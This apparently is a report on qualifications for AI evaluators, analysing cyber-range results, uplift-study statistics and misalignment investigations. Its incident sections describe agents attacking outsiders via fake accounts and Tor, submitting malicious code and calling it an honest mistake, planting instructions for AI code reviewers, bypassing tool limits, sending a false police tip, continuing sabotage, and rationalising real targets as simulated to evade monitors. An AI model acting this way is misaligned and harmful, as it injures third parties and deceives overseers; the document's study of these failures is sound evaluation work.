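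The same problem arises within a single release. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, notes whether the final safety tests used the version of the model that the company released. If the tests used an earlier version, someone has to explain why the later changes don't matter, because even a little extra training can change how a model responds.

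Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. A finding about a model's cheating might lapse when the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools. They would keep periodic assessments for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. They would also add automated monitoring, as well as reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

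On this approach, a three-year certificate could be reasonable for a company's system of internal audits, but it makes little sense for a claim that a model doesn't deceive its users, unless the company promises not to change the model during that time.

### Whether the holder can measure behaviour

The failure of these credentials to certify models leaves open whether their holders are the right people to test them.

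Anthropic's four incidents show that some of the skills transfer. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and nobody had noticed that the connection was open. A penetration tester who had passed the OSCP+ would be well suited to check whether a test environment is sealed off. Accountants learn to check that a list is complete before they sample from it, and doing so might have revealed sooner that the scan was missing transcripts.

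These skills make a measurement more trustworthy, but someone still has to interpret what the model did. ISO auditors depend heavily on interviews, but asking a model about its own conduct works badly. When the AI Security Institute asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit to the attempts and described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Even models that acknowledged the action often described it as allowed, and the institute thinks some of them may have genuinely misunderstood the rules.

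An evaluator therefore has to work out from the instructions and the record of the run whether the model cheated or made a mistake. The agent that deleted another team's file had been asked to free up space. To call the deletion cheating, the evaluator needs to know whether the agent could see that the file was in use, whether the instructions told it to check, and whether it would do the same with clearer instructions. The OSCP+ and CREST's Registered exam don't test this kind of judgment, and neither a CPA licence nor the rules for ISO 42001 auditors require anyone to demonstrate it.

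## Competence to evaluate dangerous capabilities

No existing credential covers the testing of dangerous capabilities, so a standard for it has to start from the skills that each step of the work requires.

Governments and companies have already written guidance on good evaluations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document in 2026. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a network member, the document covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, improving elicitation, and keeping logs and fixing faults. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, from the American standards agency. Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose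 AI also sets standards for evaluations. Results should reflect the model and not a fault in the test, they should carry over to conditions outside the test, and others should be able to reproduce them.

These documents mostly describe good evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, comes closer to describing good evaluators in its report on outside assessments. The report lists the expertise that different kinds of assessment need and calls for accreditation frameworks to identify qualified assessors. A competence standard could combine the material in all these documents into a list of skills, with evidence a candidate could offer for each.

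| Step | Skill | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a feared harm into a task | Describing a threat precisely enough to test | A written threat description, with the result that would change a decision |
| Choose or build the test | Knowing what a test really measures | A test the candidate built, with its trial runs and the faults they exposed |
| Elicit the model's best performance | Working with prompts, tools and computing budgets | One model's scores before and after the candidate's changes, on tasks kept aside for the purpose |
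| Compare people with and without the model | Designing a trial | A plan dated before the trial began, and the data |
| Analyse uncertainty | Statistics | A fresh analysis of somebody else's raw results |
| Report the result | Matching the conclusion to the evidence | A past report, with the candidate's own criticisms of it |
| Contain the test | Security engineering and monitoring | Records of a drill in which the candidate caught a deliberate leak |

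### From a feared harm to a test

Even when a company defines the capabilities it considers dangerous, the evaluator still has a lot to decide. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The evaluator has to decide which specific protections to install on a test system for it to count as "hardened".

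AISI's version is Zero Energy, the cyber range that two OpenAI models beat in results published on 1 December. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and a model succeeds by gaining administrative control of the research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the protections, including single sign-on, a separate workstation for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic. GPT-6 Astra beat this network in every completed run. However, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, another organisation that tests models, concluded that the same model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The findings can both be right if the two evaluators meant different protections, but someone who read only the conclusions would think one of them was wrong.

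The evaluator also needs to know who will use the result. AISI cites the French evaluation institute INESIA, which advises evaluators to establish first what decision the work will inform and what result would change the next step. If a company would add the same safeguards whether a model succeeded in 10% or 40% of attempts, there is little point in paying for enough runs to tell those rates apart.

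A common error at the next step is to choose a test that measures an easier skill than the harm requires. For example, the Frontier Model Forum says that a test of pathogen knowledge may mostly measure general microbiology. "Capture the flag" security contests have a similar weakness, because a model may be good at puzzles without being able to work its way through a company's network. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved from adapting public contests to building its own ranges because the contests were too simple, were unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

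Good tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have seen some of the older flaws during training, or the newer ones may be harder. A competent evaluator would try to find out which, perhaps by having skilled people attempt both sets. An evaluator who relied on the old test alone could not find this out, and could not tell whether the next model was better, because no model can score above 100%.

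Partial scores can give earlier warning. The Last Ones, an earlier and easier AISI range, divides an attack into 32 steps. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts but completed 22 steps on average. Anyone who saw that average would have expected more complete successes soon. Zero Energy is harder to score this way because nobody planted a route through it, so it has no obvious list of steps to count.

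### Getting the model's best performance

Some elicitation errors are mundane, such as stopping a run too early. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. Unless GPT-6 Astra had worked faster under a deadline, stopping every run after 24 hours would have turned at least six of its eleven successes into failures, and AISI would have scored the same model at 45% at most instead of 100%.

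To measure how much elicitation matters, an evaluator has to change one thing and keep the model and the test the same. Cisco did this when it compared Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and off, and the success rate of attacks changed by almost 45 percentage points. Many comparisons that look similar change something else too. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times, compared with three for the earlier version. Since the model had changed, the result doesn't show how much elicitation matters. The difference could also be due to chance, because two equally capable versions with nine successes between them in twenty attempts would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time.

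Suppose an evaluator tries twenty prompts, runs the model ten times with each and reports the best result. If the model's true success rate is 30% with every prompt, there is about a 62% chance that at least one prompt will produce six or more successes. The evaluator would report a success rate of at least 60% and credit the prompt, when the result was luck. The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and measure its success rate on another. A candidate who has done this can show an examiner both sets of scores.

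Knowing when to stop trying to elicit a capability is harder. The EU code calls for evaluators to match the elicitation that people misusing the model could realistically manage. That target is sensible but keeps changing, because attackers may have years to work on a released model and evaluators often have weeks. Zorz notes AISI's warning that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve on its results. An evaluator can at least plot the score against effort. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the evaluator should report it as a minimum.

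### Comparing people with and without the model

Zero Energy tested models working alone, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. For some threats, the human matters more. A model can't do laboratory work without equipment and a person or machine to operate it, so the question in biology is often whether access to the model lets people do things they otherwise couldn't.

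An uplift study tests whether a model helps people do dangerous work. Evaluators randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task and ordinary resources such as a search engine, but only one group can also use the model. The task has to be a harmless stand-in, such as growing a safe laboratory organism, and the evaluator must argue that it needs many of the same skills as the dangerous work.

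Say there are twenty people in each group, and six succeed without the model and ten with it. The model seems to have raised the success rate from 30% to 50%. But the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{20}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{20}}\approx 0.15$$

so an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 50. The study can't rule out that the model is useless, or that it more than doubles the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 50%, the evaluator would need about 90 people in each group. A common error is to run the small study, find no statistically significant difference and report that the model gives no uplift.

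Participants can also skew the results. Many people now ask a chatbot for help out of habit, and if members of the comparison group do so at home, the study will make the new model look less useful than it is. The people given the model may also be bad at using it. A determined attacker would practise, so it seems fair to give that group some training first.

Not every evaluation needs a trial like this. If a model acts alone, it may be enough to know how long people take to do the same task. Infosecurity Magazine gives a figure of about 20 hours for The Last Ones, but such a figure means little unless the evaluator says which people it describes.

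### What the Zero Energy runs show

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished. The formula for clean samples also works for unbroken success, and gives 95% lower bounds on the success rate of $0.05^{1/12}$, or 78%, for GPT-6.2 Astra and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. The bound for GPT-6 Astra assumes that the unfinished runs stopped for reasons unrelated to how well the model was doing. If three runs were unfinished and all would have failed, the success rate would be 11 out of 14, or 79%, instead of 100%.

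OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Those failures are informative only if it had enough attempts, since even ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. Still, the gap between it and the newer models is too large to explain easily by chance.

All of these runs took place on one network. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra can beat Zero Energy reliably, but for generalising to other companies' networks the sample size is one, and more runs on the same range would not change that.

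The most important limitation is probably that the range had no defenders. Its machines had automatic protection, but nobody investigated alerts or disconnected a compromised computer. In an exercise published in August, a team from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, attacked two real organisations in the same way. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at a water utility isolated affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes, while a government organisation never responded. Attentive defenders would have many chances to notice a model that needs 15 hours to finish.

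*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the utility's quick reaction stopped the attack from going further, but IntelFusions says the attacking team eventually took over both networks. Both could be true if the exercise let the attackers resume after defenders had caught them. In any case, Irregular's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra improved little at hiding from defenders. It succeeded in 52% of evasion challenges, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it scored 100% in the simulated network attacks. An evaluator should therefore be reluctant to assume that the result would be the same with a good security team on duty.

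Because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the result doesn't measure the risk from an ordinary user, which requires a test with the safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Multiplying a 100% success rate by the remaining 8.5% wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the risk. A long attack may need many forbidden requests, which would make it harder than that figure suggests, while an attacker who can reword a refused request may succeed more often.

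AISI meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a faulty router let them reach protected internal services directly, so the runs can't show that either model could have got in from outside. They do show what the models could do from a better starting position, perhaps like that of an attacker who has already connected a device to the network. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the setup error can't fully explain the newer models' success. Fixing the router and repeating the test would show how much the error mattered. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, twelve more runs would cost about $2,000 in model usage.

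Other features of the range made it harder than a real target. Most organisations have employees to trick and forgotten old systems, but the range had neither. But AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. An evaluator can't count the limitations on each side and assume that they cancel out.

A cautious report could say that, with safeguards off and nobody responding, GPT-6.2 Astra reliably took control of one small, well-protected network, starting from a position with direct access to internal services. AISI goes further and says the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The word "support" seems fair. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models found routes that nobody had placed there, which bears directly on the part of the threshold about new strategies.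 The runs provide much less evidence about the part that mentions "many" real-world systems.

OpenAI had earlier written only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. That is a much weaker claim than saying Astra has reached it, and candidates should be able to explain what evidence each claim would need. The Frontier Model Forum's list of common reasoning errors would be useful here. It includes treating a lack of evidence as proof of safety, ignoring inconvenient findings and assuming too readily that attackers won't manage a simple technique.

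### Keeping the test contained

The better an evaluator is at eliciting a model's capabilities, the more harm a test can do if the model acts outside the test environment. During a cyber test of Claude Mythos 5, an agent took unsanctioned actions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The AI Security Institute explained that it had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agent had not escaped. It had also disabled the provider's cyber safeguards to measure the model's maximum capability, as was common practice. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that in this incident and two others, people set an agent a task and did not fully monitor it in real time.

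In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

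On 18 July, an Anthropic model used one of the forms, a police tip line, to send Philadelphia police false information about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company took more than two months to find out. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The tip apparently did not divert police resources, but a detective who took it seriously could have spent weeks on it. If anyone at Anthropic had been watching, they could have withdrawn it the same afternoon.

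To solve this problem, the evaluator would have needed a rule about actions, such as allowing an agent to read pages but requiring it to ask before submitting a form. A firewall would not have been enough, because the model was using a public website in the ordinary way. Claude's use of link shorteners shows why somebody also has to test the rules, since a model may find a permitted tool that lets it do something forbidden.

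Someone has to check that a test meant to be offline actually is. The four more serious incidents that Anthropic reported earlier in the year happened in an environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner. When two organisations share a test, a competent evaluator would agree in writing who checks that it is offline, and then try to reach an outside website from inside the test environment before starting the model.

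Detection is a separate skill from prevention. The fourth of those incidents happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It has since added an automatic monitor. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the monitor blocks an action when a model tries aggressively to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also found faults in its own test environments that models had exploited, though none led to outside systems being compromised.

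*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This is safer, but an evaluator who wants to know how well a model can research a topic online now has to build a convincing copy of part of the web, and the model may notice that it is a copy. A standard for evaluators should expect candidates to weigh live access against a simulated copy for a particular test, and to know whom to call when something goes wrong.

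### A common core and separate specialisms

An evaluator who can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks would still be a poor choice to test whether it helps with biological weapons. That test requires judging whether a laboratory plan would work, which experience in breaking into networks doesn't teach. The Frontier Model Forum calls for cybersecurity specialists to evaluate cyber risks and biologists to evaluate biological ones, and it finds that few people combine deep knowledge of AI with knowledge of such a field.

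Tests of autonomous AI research measure how much of the work of improving AI systems a model can do by itself. They require yet another kind of evaluator, one who knows what makes a research task hard and how long a good researcher would take to complete it.

| | Biology | Cyber | Autonomous AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can test | Written problems and harmless laboratory tasks | Attacks on simulated networks | Real research tasks with a fixed computing budget |
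| Most useful human comparison | Volunteers with and without the model | Security professionals on the same network | Researchers with the same time and computers |
| Typical mistake | Treating textbook knowledge as practical skill | Treating an undefended network as a real one | Treating tasks with automatic scores as typical research |
| Special containment problem | The transcripts may contain dangerous information | The agent may reach real systems | The agent may change code or use computers that the developer relies on |

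A single credential would hide these differences. Someone could earn it entirely on cyber tests, and a company choosing an evaluator in a hurry could reasonably assume that it covered biology too. A better credential would have a common core and name the holder's specialism. The core could include setting objectives, elicitation on harmless tasks, statistics, reading logs, containment and reporting, because an error in any of these can ruin a test in any of the three fields. The specialism would cover understanding the threat, building tests and interpreting what the model did.

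Evaluators work in teams, so a biologist need not also be a statistician. But the members still have to understand enough of one another's work to notice when something is wrong. Suppose a model's laboratory plan ends before the final step, and the team marks it as a failure. A biologist might know that any technician could supply the missing step. An AI specialist might notice that the answer had hit a length limit and that the model would otherwise have supplied the step. If neither looks at the other's part of the record, the team will wrongly report that the model can't produce a workable plan.

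The specialisms would probably need renewing more often than the core. Core subjects such as statistics change slowly, but AI capabilities do not. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to complete its test attack on a small, weakly defended network, and by December two models had beaten its hardest range. Someone who qualified in April by building a test like the first would have had to learn a good deal more to build one like the second.

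## Competence to evaluate misalignment

Someone who evaluates misalignment needs the common core of skills, but must also find out what a model tends to do, which is harder than finding out what it can do. The AI Security Institute calls these tests "still nascent" because the evaluator must determine whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance. When a model does something harmful that nobody asked for, two competent evaluators may read the same record and disagree about why it did so.

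### Four explanations for a bad action

Suppose a pharmacy has an AI agent check its vaccine fridges every night. The vaccines must stay below 8°C. One night the log shows that one fridge reached 12°C, but the agent reports that every fridge stayed cold enough.

The agent may have been unable to read the log. It may have misunderstood the situation, for example by assuming that the warm fridge was empty. It may have followed a bad instruction from the pharmacist, such as "send the inspector a report confirming that all fridges passed". Or training may have given it an unintended aim, such as getting its tasks marked as complete, and a warm fridge would keep this task open. Each case calls for a different remedy, and only the last is clearly misalignment.

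To tell them apart, the evaluator has to change one thing at a time and run the agent repeatedly.

| Explanation | What the evaluator changes | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Supplies the log in a simpler format | The false reports stop |
| Misunderstanding | States that every fridge holds vaccines | The false reports stop |
| Bad instruction | Asks for a list of any fridges above 8°C | The false reports stop |
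| Unintended aim | Lets the agent complete the task by reporting a fault | The false reports stop, although the other changes made little difference |

If the agent hid the warm fridge in 16 of 40 runs of the original task, in 14 or 15 after each of the first three changes, and in 2 after the fourth, chance would be a poor explanation for the final drop. The fall from 40% to 5% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18 to 52 percentage points. The evaluator would still need another experiment to learn the agent's exact aim, which might be to finish tasks or to avoid complaints. More than one explanation can also be true, since a vague instruction makes it easier for the agent to pursue an unintended aim.

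### The July 2026 incident

The incident in which Claude Mythos 5 targeted people on GitHub shows how hard this is. The agents' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the task 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

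In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted routes and failed. It then decided that a public GitHub project might offer a way in, although the project's developer had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get past GitHub's sign-up checks. It submitted malicious code and emailed the developer to urge approval. When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called it an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it and tried to add it again. It also used fake identities to press for approval, which never came. AISI's general security monitoring noticed the Tor traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began.

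Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that, among the eight less serious runs, Anthropic found six in which the model repeatedly guessed the evaluation computer's password and five in which it tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers. Anthropic considered the GitHub case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software.

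Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but that figure shouldn't be treated as the model's rate of misbehaviour because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting other agents on the same challenge to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

Some of the instructions were also faulty. In some runs, the prompt prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution, and Mythos 5 tried to attack that network in seven of its ten runs with such a prompt. AISI had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because it thought models with alignment training didn't need such instructions. But in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompts can't fully explain the misbehavior.

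Mythos 5 may also have misunderstood the situation. It called the developer a "persona", as if AISI had invented the developer for the exercise. If the model sincerely took the developer for a fictional character, its conduct would look much more like a mistake.

### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study for AISI. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the connection led to the live internet, that the developer's account was older than the exercise, and that an attack would affect real people. A simulator generated the responses to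 the model's next actions, so nothing reached the real GitHub.

The study ran ten models 25 times at each of nine levels, from none of the 16 clarifications to all of them. In separate runs, the models were asked directly whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 runs. After about four clarifications, it would usually answer, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. If it had simply misunderstood, its attacks should have become rarer as clarifications were added.

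An explicit order had much more effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This partly supports the idea that AISI's instructions were at fault, since a clear prohibition in the original prompt might have prevented most of the harm the model attempted. But one of the 16 clarifications had already put the developer out of scope. And 12% is a high rate for attacking a third party after an order not to, although with only 25 runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

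The 25 out of 25 figure counts preparing an attack as "continuing", and every run began after Mythos 5 had already posted a malicious bug report. The result shows how hard the model was to stop once it had started, but is little evidence of how often it would start.

The model's answers about the developer were revealing too. In 90% of them, it cited a file called CLAUDE.md in the project as a sign that the developer was simulated, although the file is equally likely if a real person uses Claude to help write code. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, when the year really was 2026. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the developer simulated as the attack proceeded, although the evidence it was collecting mostly pointed the other way. (Claude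 Opus 5 made that judgment about the evidence, and it had attacked in the same experiment, so a careful evaluator would check some of its classifications by hand.)

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. That counts as an unintended aim, though a much narrower one than wanting to escape human control. They admit their evidence about the cause is indirect.

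The wording of a question can change the findings. When asked whether an attack would cause harm, six of the seven models in the study's main comparison said it would and still frequently attacked. When asked only whether the developer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. An evaluator who had asked only one of these questions could have confidently reported either result, depending on which one they chose.

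### One rate for each set of scenarios

AISI's researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the July behaviour was a fluke. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts and gave the model a legitimate target, and the researchers recorded whether the model attacked anyone else.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason when it didn't |
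|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

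The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so it might behave worse if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave reasons a developer would hope for. Its 300 clean runs, three for each scenario, put the 95% upper bound on its rate between 1% and 3%, depending on how much information the repeats added. Opus 4.8's measured rate may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text the model could handle before they were due to end.

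Test results depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, where the task could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. AISI reported 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The two teams set different tasks and counted different actions, so both results can be right. A reader who didn't know the scenarios would have little idea what to expect from the models based on either team's figures.

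A careful evaluator can still give false reassurance by testing the wrong scenarios. Before release, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8, but in AISI's test Mythos 5 attacked outsiders more than seven times as often. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release work gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real, but it has now added one.

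Building a good scenario therefore takes attention to detail and an ability to imagine how a task might go wrong. Scoring it takes the same care. For one scenario, Anthropic invented an alignment project at an AI company to test whether a model would secretly alter the work. Some models made unauthorised changes but disclosed them. An evaluator who recorded only whether the work had changed would not have distinguished these models from ones that hid their changes.

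Results can also depend on whether a test starts before or after sabotage has begun. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models working as coding assistants. In later tests, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview didn't start sabotage unprompted but continued it at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6. An evaluator who reported only that the model didn't start sabotage would have made it look safer than the full result did.

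### When the model suspects a test

A test may overstate how dangerous a model is if the model detects signs that its surroundings are fake and attacks targets it would leave alone in reality. The test may also understate the danger, because a model that detects signs that it is being examined may behave unusually well.

In 89% of runs in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Astra was correct, so its 32% attack rate may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. AISI therefore left Astra out of its main analysis of the replayed incident. A standard should give credit for this restraint, because leaving out a striking result is harder than publishing it with a caveat.

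In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test. Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often and attacked much less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the drop in attacks, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

A low measured attack rate may mean that the model rarely attacks or that it recognises tests. If a model attacks in 20% of runs when it suspects nothing, never attacks when it suspects a test, and suspects a test 95% of the time, the measured rate will be 1%. Counting only the runs in which the model mentioned no suspicion may not solve this, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. When AISI's researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment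 test 45% of the time, although the question may have prompted some of those answers.

A better approach is to keep the incentive to misbehave the same and vary the signs that the task is a test, much as AISI varied the signs that the developer was real. If misbehaviour rises as the task becomes more realistic, the original test underestimated it. If the rate does not change, the model may be consistent, or the evaluator may have missed a clue that revealed the test.

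Evaluators also need to scrutinise the opposite excuse, that the model attacked only because it thought everything was simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models seemed to believe they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, although that traffic was real. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as fake.

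### What a model writes about itself

In July, Anthropic said that three earlier incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems, were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Its main evidence was that Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September, after more work, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

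The later work compared what the models wrote with what they did when the evidence changed. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. Misunderstanding explains much of its behaviour in that case, though the model was reckless not to check.

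Mythos 5, by contrast, sometimes responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise them as signs of a real system. Clearer evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

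A third model, which Anthropic has not released, stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. It may therefore have stopped by chance the first time, though someone who read only that transcript might have praised its judgment.

Written reasoning is still very useful. AISI's researchers say they couldn't have understood the incident without it, and Mythos 5's notes in their experiments included plans for disguising the malicious code. But models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour, and plausible reasoning can mislead both automatic reviewers and people. Anthropic found that one set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's account led them to classify the environment as fake. Its new monitors that can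 block actions in real time caught the attack reliably.

A candidate for a credential should be able to list possible explanations for why a model wrote a sentence such as "this developer is simulated". The model might believe it, might have concluded it because that made the task easier, or might be writing what a reader would accept. The candidate should then propose an experiment whose result would differ between these explanations.

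### How access limits the findings

Even an excellent evaluator can't run some of these experiments through the ordinary service that customers use.

| Access | What it allows an evaluator to find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How often a model takes a visible action in chosen scenarios | How often a model sends malicious code to an outsider |
| Full written reasoning | What reasons the model gives, and how often it mentions a test | GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical barriers |
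| Original records that the evaluator can edit and resume | Whether a particular fact or instruction would have changed what happened | An explicit order usually stopped Mythos 5, while added facts did not |
| The model's internals | Whether its internal activity fits what it writes | Anthropic found weak signs that some of Mythos 5's statements didn't match its internal state |
| Training data and earlier versions | Where a tendency came from | Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not increase during training |

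Reading a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning can reverse a finding. When AISI ran its replays with summaries, 15% to 45% of the records, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues think these refusals came from a second model that was writing the summaries. An evaluator with only the summaries might have reported that the tested model had refused and then attacked anyway.

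Evaluators need separate expertise to interpret a model's internals. They may find a pattern in the numbers a model computes that usually accompanies false statements, but they have to show that the pattern means the same thing in a new situation. Anthropic describes its own evidence of this kind as weak, and a candidate who presented it as a lie detector would be overstating it.

AISI's researchers suspect that Mythos 5's motivated reasoning arose because training rewarded the model for reaching convenient conclusions, but they had no details of the training. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in the training records, but they did not become more common as training went on. It therefore doubts that its training tasks directly encouraged such reasoning, and it found no definite root cause. Outsiders can't check this conclusion without the same records. Anthropic has agreed to give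 METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks to investigate the earlier incidents.

A credential should never replace a statement of what the evaluator could access. A report that a model "shows no sign of hidden aims" means something very different if the evaluator only sent it a thousand prompts than if they could also inspect its training.

### Whether the science is ready for a standard

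Some people who evaluate misalignment doubt that the field is mature enough to support firm conclusions. Anthropic calls it "unsettled science" and says that nobody yet knows how to build alignment tests that represent how a system behaves in use. AISI and Anthropic shared unredacted transcripts and discussed their findings, but they still disagree about why the newer models attacked less. An examiner would struggle to mark a candidate's answer to a question that two of the best-equipped teams can't settle. A premature standard could also entrench today's methods and give official weight to guesses.

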